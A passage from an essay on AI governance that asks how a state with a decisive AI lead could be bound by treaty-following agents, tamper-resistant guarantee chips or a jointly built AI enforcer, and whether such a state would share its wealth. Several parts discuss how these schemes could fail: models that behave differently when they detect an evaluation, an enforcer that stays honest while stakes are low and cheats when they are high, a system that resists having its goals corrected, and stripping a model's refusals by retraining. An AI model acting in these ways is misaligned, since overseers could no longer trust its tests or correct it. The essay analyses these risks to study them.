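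Law-following AI is still largely a research programme. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable form of AI technology". Maas and Olasunkanmi thought in December 2025 that existing agents were too unreliable to follow treaties in practice, but expected suitable ones in the near to medium term.

### Hardware that enforces agreed limits

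Special chips could make these limits harder to remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and stop it from breaking agreed rules. For instance, a chip might run only approved versions of a model and disable itself if somebody tried to open the enclosure.

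Rival states would have to trust the design. Some people suspect that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so others may fear a similar weakness in this design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one of the extra processors. Every output would have to pass through both, and the chip would lock if they disagreed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be of little use to the bloc that made it. The blocs could also put one side's protective enclosure inside the other's.

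Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand and could recognise any altered chip, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and a more than 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. Filling a secret data centre with altered chips would therefore be risky, but a state that wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system might need to alter only one chip.

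The technology was not ready in 2026. In February of that year, Patell and Guest cited a 2025 estimate that it might take several years to develop. Existing security chips could provide a quick but imperfect start. Most commercial designs assume attackers much weaker than a government, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that states might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. The parties would also have to deal with the powerful chips that companies had already built without the extra processor.

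### A jointly built AI with its own weapons

Each of these devices leaves the leader in charge of its own armed forces. A more radical idea is for rival states to build an AI together, give it enough weapons to overpower any of them, and have it enforce rules they have agreed on. The AI would be a third party strong enough to make states keep their agreements, which international politics has always lacked.

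States have sometimes created an authority over themselves. The American states gave military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in return for rules that bind the others too. Rival great powers have never gone that far. Each would fear that the people running the authority favoured the other side, or that their successors would abandon the original rules.

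An AI might avoid both problems. The rivals could train it together, inspect it, and hold its weights jointly so that none could change it alone. It would have no home country and would never retire. Human institutions have to replace their members every few decades, and each generation may read the founding documents differently. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that digital error correction could preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals almost perfectly, and that advanced AI systems could keep pursuing those goals competently. It concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

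An AI trained to care about applying the rules would be a new answer to Hobbes's regress of judges. A human enforcer needs a reason to keep enforcing, so someone else must be able to reward or punish it. The AI would already have a reason from its training. But it could also become the new sovereign that Hobbes described, so a great deal depends on whether the training worked.

The states wouldn't need complete proof that it had, as long as they preferred the arrangement to the likely alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind within months. They could start with a narrow agreement and widen it as they gained confidence. Leaders who already relied on AI to run their armies and economies might also find it less strange to trust it with a treaty.

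*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses a milder version, in which several AI systems jointly build a more powerful one to judge whether each of them intends to keep its promises. They might accept this arbiter more easily because it would not punish anyone. It would have to stay well ahead of the systems it judged, and according to the essay, the gains from better agreements might not always cover the expense. The arbiter could warn other states about a leader's intentions, but they could act on the warning only if it came before the leader had a decisive advantage.

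### Testing the enforcer

States would want to test a joint enforcer, or a treaty-following agent, before relying on it. But Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation, so good test results are weaker evidence than they seem.

This matters more for an enforcer than for most AI systems, because its most important decision would be how to respond when a superpower breaks its treaty, and it would have faced that situation only in simulations. It might behave well in all of them and badly in the real case, or mistake the real breach for another test and do nothing. Its record in small disputes would be only weak evidence of how it would handle a real breach because, according to the essay on commitment, an agent that plans to cheat when the stakes are high has good reason to be honest while they are low.

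Researchers might learn more by examining how the model works internally, or by testing it on situations it can't tell from real ones. Rival states could also each run their own tests, since a deceptive model would have to fool every method they used. These methods could raise their confidence in the model a good deal, though probably not enough for many governments to hand over their nuclear weapons.

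### Secret systems, retraining and successors

Even a perfectly reliable AI would not bind the leader if the leader had another one. Patell and Guest point out that rivals would need to know both that the systems they could see were safe and that no other powerful systems existed. To rule out hidden systems, rivals might have to track most of the leader's computing power, which the leader would resist for fear of exposing its secrets.

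Hiding a large AI project is difficult, though. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider several ways to do it, including renting data centres abroad, converting Bitcoin mines and building underground. Other states could look for unusual electricity use, track chip shipments and use spies. They are most likely to detect a hidden project while powerful AI needs enormous data centres, and would be less likely to if better methods let a state do the same work with fewer chips.

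Whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that people with access to the weights can remove a model's refusals cheaply. An inspector who approved a treaty-following agent would therefore know little about the version running a few days later. Joint control of the weights, or hardware that ran only approved versions, would help, because the leader would then have to break into the hardware or train a new model from scratch.

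A new model could also come from the AI itself, since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on any successor that would not carry the same limits. They doubt that such a rule could survive many generations, and they warn that it could be dangerous. Developers often need to change a model's goals to correct a mistake, and a system following this rule would resist such changes.

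A device that nobody can switch off would also enforce a bad agreement. The agreement's terms would reflect each side's strength at the time of signing and might leave most countries with very little. If the AI served the leaders of the great powers personally, those leaders could permanently divide the world among themselves.

The parties could allow amendments. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that states would update by consensus or a large majority, with a basic set to fall back on. But any procedure for changing the rules might let the leader out of its promise, because it could bribe or threaten the others until they voted to release it. Requiring the weaker states' consent would protect them much better if the enforcer could also shield them from threats while they decided.

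### Do these devices replace leverage?

Aarne and Petrie concentrate on how to detect attacks on their hardware, and assume that states could then deter those attacks by threatening to retaliate. Such threats would not deter a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Inspectors might find its secret chip factory and have no way to close it. Treaty-following agents and defensive weapons have the same weakness, because they restrain the leader only until it builds replacements without those limits. Somebody must still be able to stop it from building them.

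Pledged chips and automatic penalties don't need anybody else to be strong, except to protect the pledge or the switch. They still rely on leverage, because the leader could lose its chips or power supply, so they don't show that a promise can hold without it. The leader creates this leverage deliberately, and it lasts until the leader can recover or replace what it would lose. The joint enforcer with its own weapons could last much longer, but it too would restrain the leader by being able to hurt it, with a machine doing this instead of rival states.

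Other states would therefore have to use most of their influence before the device existed, to get the leader to install it. For example, makers of advanced chips could refuse to sell any without a guarantee processor while the leader still had no other supplier. A nuclear power could ask for a share in controlling a joint enforcer while its own weapons still worked. Once installed, the device might protect these states even after they had lost their influence.

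Guarantee hardware may take several more years. If the leader's advantage becomes decisive before then, the others will no longer have the influence to get it installed. They might do better to ask early for measures that need no new technology, such as moving a large share of the leader's chips abroad, to gain time to develop the hardware.

A leading state could also install such a device even if no foreign state had leverage over it, because its current government sincerely wanted to keep its promises and worried that later governments might break them. The device would still have to withstand those later governments, which would inherit the weights, the factories and the army, and might want to use them for something else.

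## Would a state that cannot be punished share anyway?

A state that nobody could punish might still share its wealth because it wanted to. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they would have no right to property. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and our "compassion and kindness" would be the only check on what we did to them.

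In Hume's account, keeping promises is part of justice. People ought to keep them because this secures mutual trust that benefits everyone, but the strong don't need the trust of creatures who must give up whatever the strong want. Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that such creatures could obey and resent their position but would have no part in the conventions that create rights. A promise to helpless states would therefore give a hegemon no reason to share beyond any kindness it already felt.

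Hume was not very hopeful about kindness either. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to think they were dealing with such creatures and had made them throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

The Athenians were blunter in 416 BC, when they sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against the small island of Melos. In Thucydides' account, their envoys refused to discuss justice, which they said arises only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The envoys offered to let the Melians keep their land in return for tribute. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

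But Athens still had something to fear. Its envoys explained that if they left a weak island alone, their subjects would take it as weakness and might revolt. A state that was truly safe would not need to make an example of anyone. It could leave Melos in peace, though nothing would oblige it to.

Many philosophers reject the idea that justice depends on equal strength. Brian Barry argued in a 1978 essay that people normally think justice matters most where power is very unequal, because the weak need it there. In his view, fair terms are those that people could accept from an impartial standpoint, whatever their bargaining power. If Barry is right, the hegemon ought to keep its promise to states that cannot hurt it. Its citizens then have a reason to insist that it does, but the other states cannot conclude from this that the citizens will insist.

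### The argument from abundance

The most hopeful answer is that a very rich state would need only a little goodwill to share a lot. Rudolf Laine applies this argument to foreigners in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). Suppose only the United States gets rich from AI, its government gives nothing away, and American billionaires spend 1% of their wealth on foreigners. Once their wealth had doubled 16 times, that 1% could give every person on Earth $500,000. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

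The blogger Scott Alexander joked in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) that the worst outcome under a few AI oligarchs would be owning a moon in one of their galaxies. His *Open Thread 415* argues more seriously that after hundredfold growth, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people without savings as well off as they are now, and that after millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

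Nearly all of that goes to other Americans, however. The government's foreign aid was only about 0.24% of national income in 2023. But if the American economy grew a thousandfold and that share stayed the same, aid would come to roughly $9,000 a year for every person outside the country.

A simple model shows what this reasoning depends on. Suppose a state puts a weight of 0.01 on other countries' consumption and 0.99 on its own, and that the value of each is the logarithm of its size, so that every doubling is worth the same. If the state controls output *Y* and gives away *G*, it chooses *G* to maximise:

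0.99 ln(*Y* − *G*) + 0.01 ln *G*

The state's best choice is *G* = 0.01*Y*, so it gives away 1% of *Y* however rich it is. If *Y* is a thousand times the world's present output, the gift is ten times present output, or about $140,000 a year for each person alive today.

If the state instead values both kinds of consumption linearly, so that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, it gives nothing at any level of wealth, because it would lose 0.99 and gain 0.01 from each unit it gave away. The table also includes the two mixed cases, with all amounts in multiples of the world's present output.

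| Value of its own consumption | Value of others' consumption | Gift when output is 1 | Gift when output is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 10 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0 | 901 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third row is the argument from abundance at its strongest. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains that people's wants for themselves are usually satisfied faster than their wish to do good, so someone with even a weak preference for helping others would spend almost everything on it once rich enough. But in the fourth row the wish to help is satisfied first, and the others get no more from a state a thousand times richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most resources will go to whichever wants are satisfied most slowly, which may have nothing to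 do with helping anyone.

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* uses the same logarithmic scale to argue that abundance makes greed less tempting. Suppose two states each have half of today's resources, and the total is about to grow a thousandfold. On this scale, a state gains 6.9 by taking half of the new total and 7.5 by taking 90%. It would do better to settle for half if trying for 90% carried more than about an 8% chance of a conflict that left it where it started. But a state with nobody to fear faces no such risk, so it still does better by taking 90%. Drexler's argument is a good reason to divide the gains before any state has a decisive lead, but once a state has that lead, the argument gives it much less reason to share.

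### Do the rich run out of things to want?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a version of the argument that concerns AI systems rather than states. In this version, a machine that captured the sun's whole output would spare the Earth its sunlight because doing so would take less than a billionth of that energy. Yudkowsky replies that being able to afford a gift easily does not make anyone want to give it. He says that Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, would refuse a request for $77.

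A state run by people will probably include some who care about foreigners, so it is unlikely to give foreigners' welfare exactly zero weight. How much it would share is harder to predict. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn around $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. People who could buy any ordinary thing they want many times over still keep most of their money. That share looks closer to the first row of the table than the third, and it would be good enough for the recipients if it lasted.

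Extra wealth might stay valuable to the very rich, because AI could create new things for them to want. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) points out that another mansion is soon worth very little to its owner, but another thousand years of life may still be worth a lot. If advanced technology let people turn energy into more years of life, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that if people have any linear wants at all, meaning wants where each extra unit is worth as much as the last, these will determine most of their spending once they are very rich. States may have such wants too, such as settling as much of space as possible with their own people.

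The number of people who share power also affects how much a state gives. Suppose each of a million citizens values a dollar spent on foreigners a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on himself. None of them would give anything alone. But a one-dollar tax on everyone would fund a million dollars of aid, which each citizen values at $1,000, so all of them should vote for it. A dictator with the same preferences would have to pay for all the aid himself, so he would give nothing. If AI let one person rule without the others, foreigners could lose this aid even if he was no more selfish than the people he replaced.

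But voters might prefer to spend the tax on each other. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to his nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. He would get more from a deal with a billion fellow nationalists than from one with all ten billion people. And some people may set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes, so sharing the bill wouldn't make them give more.

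### Would the generosity last?

Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that a dominant state can make a large sacrifice for people who can't hurt it. From 1807 Britain spent sixty years suppressing other countries' Atlantic slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this cost about 1.8% of British national income a year. They attribute the campaign mainly to domestic politics, since governments often needed the votes of a religious minority that cared intensely about slavery. During the same decades the British navy forced China to open its ports, so people in one part of the world could not infer from Britain's conduct elsewhere how it would treat them.

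American aid has been less durable. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched a programme to treat HIV abroad, mostly in Africa, and presidents of both parties kept it going. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid, and by March his administration had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, the main aid agency. Some HIV treatment continued under a waiver, but many clinics closed. The recipients had relied on the programme for two decades and could do almost nothing about the cuts.

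This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, and it gets worse with time. If each new government has a 90% chance of being as generous as the last, the chance that the state stays generous through ten changes of government is about 35%. A later government could resume the aid, but it could not bring back a country that an earlier one had destroyed.

Power might also change the people who hold it, but the best-known experiments on this are weak evidence. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over somebody were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. The Many Labs 3 project repeated one of their experiments with about 3,000 people in 2016 and did not find the effect.

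A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues is more relevant because it gave people real power over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could take more for themselves at the group's expense. They did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more ways to do it. Leaders who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This was one set of laboratory games with modest stakes, so it is weak evidence of how much worse a president would behave.

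The dictator game offers a more direct comparison. One person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of more than a hundred studies found that people gave away about 28% on average, although over a third gave nothing. But when John List let the person dividing the money take up to $5 from the stranger as well as give, the share who gave anything fell from about 70% to about 10%. A hegemon can also take, and its people might think that leaving weaker countries alone is generous enough.

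### Giving goods and giving power

A state that shares its goods may not share its power. It can give away 1% of its output, make everyone else rich, and still have 99% left. But if it gives the others 1% of the votes on how it uses its AI, they can't block anything. To protect them, it would have to give them enough votes to stop it, and becoming richer would not make up for that loss of control.

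Rivalry for rank causes a similar problem. Alexander concedes that some people would mind if a neighbour had a moon 20% bigger than theirs. A hegemon that wanted to be the richest could still give a great deal away, as long as it kept its lead. Drexler also thinks large differences in wealth are compatible with high living standards for everyone. But he accepts that the wish for power over others remains a problem, because no amount of growth lets every country control the rest.

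A well-meaning leader may even prefer to share in ways that keep other countries dependent. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to share AI models while limiting the risk of misuse. The leader could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, monitor their use and keep the ability to cut off access. These are sensible precautions against terrorists and hostile governments, but the ability to cut off access would also let the leader shut down another country's hospitals and banks if they had come to run on its models.

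A state that gives money away has less control over how it is used. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* writes that "Property is power", because people with more of it can use it to take things from those with less. Countries that received ten times the world's present output could build formidable armies. A cautious leader would probably forbid this, making the wealth conditional on their staying militarily weak.

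### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to such an arrangement even if the leader never abused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere with him at any time without having to answer for it. Pettit calls this domination, and it does harm even when the master leaves the slave alone, because the slave has a reason to flatter him and watch his moods. A government that depended on a hegemon's gifts would similarly have a reason to keep quiet when the hegemon mistreated someone else.

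Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, reply that people's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with them, rather than on whether others could. If a hegemon were almost certain never to interfere, its neighbours would have lost very little freedom. Many small countries already live beside a state that could overrun them, and some are among the richest and freest in the world.

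Carter and Kramer seem right that weaker states should not refuse great wealth just because it comes from a master. If the alternative is war or lasting poverty, accepting the gifts may be the better choice. But their reply applies only if the gifts are reliable. If a court or a legislature in which the weaker states have a veto secures the gifts, those states aren't simply at the master's mercy. If the gifts depend on the character of the current leaders, the weaker states need to keep those leaders friendly and hope that the next ones are similar.

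Recipients who value wealth on the same logarithmic scale that makes the leader generous should be cautious. On that scale, a tenfold rise in income is as good as a fall to a tenth is bad, so a country could accept almost a 50% chance of the fall if it would otherwise get the rise. If abuse would leave it with a thousandth of its income, it should accept no more than a 25% chance of abuse for the same possible gain. If abuse could mean what happened at Melos, no gain in wealth would justify any risk of it. Real governments are not that cautious, but they have good reason to worry more about the worst outcome than about the size of the gift.

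Goodwill can therefore support a forecast, which is best for modest gifts of goods from a state where many people share power. Other countries can use the forecast when they decide whether to fight. The rival in the earlier example would rather wait than fight if it was at least 80% sure of the leader's restraint, so an 85% chance of continued goodwill would be enough to keep the peace. That chance would not justify scrapping the rival's nuclear submarines, because if the forecast were wrong, the leader could stop the rival from building new ones.
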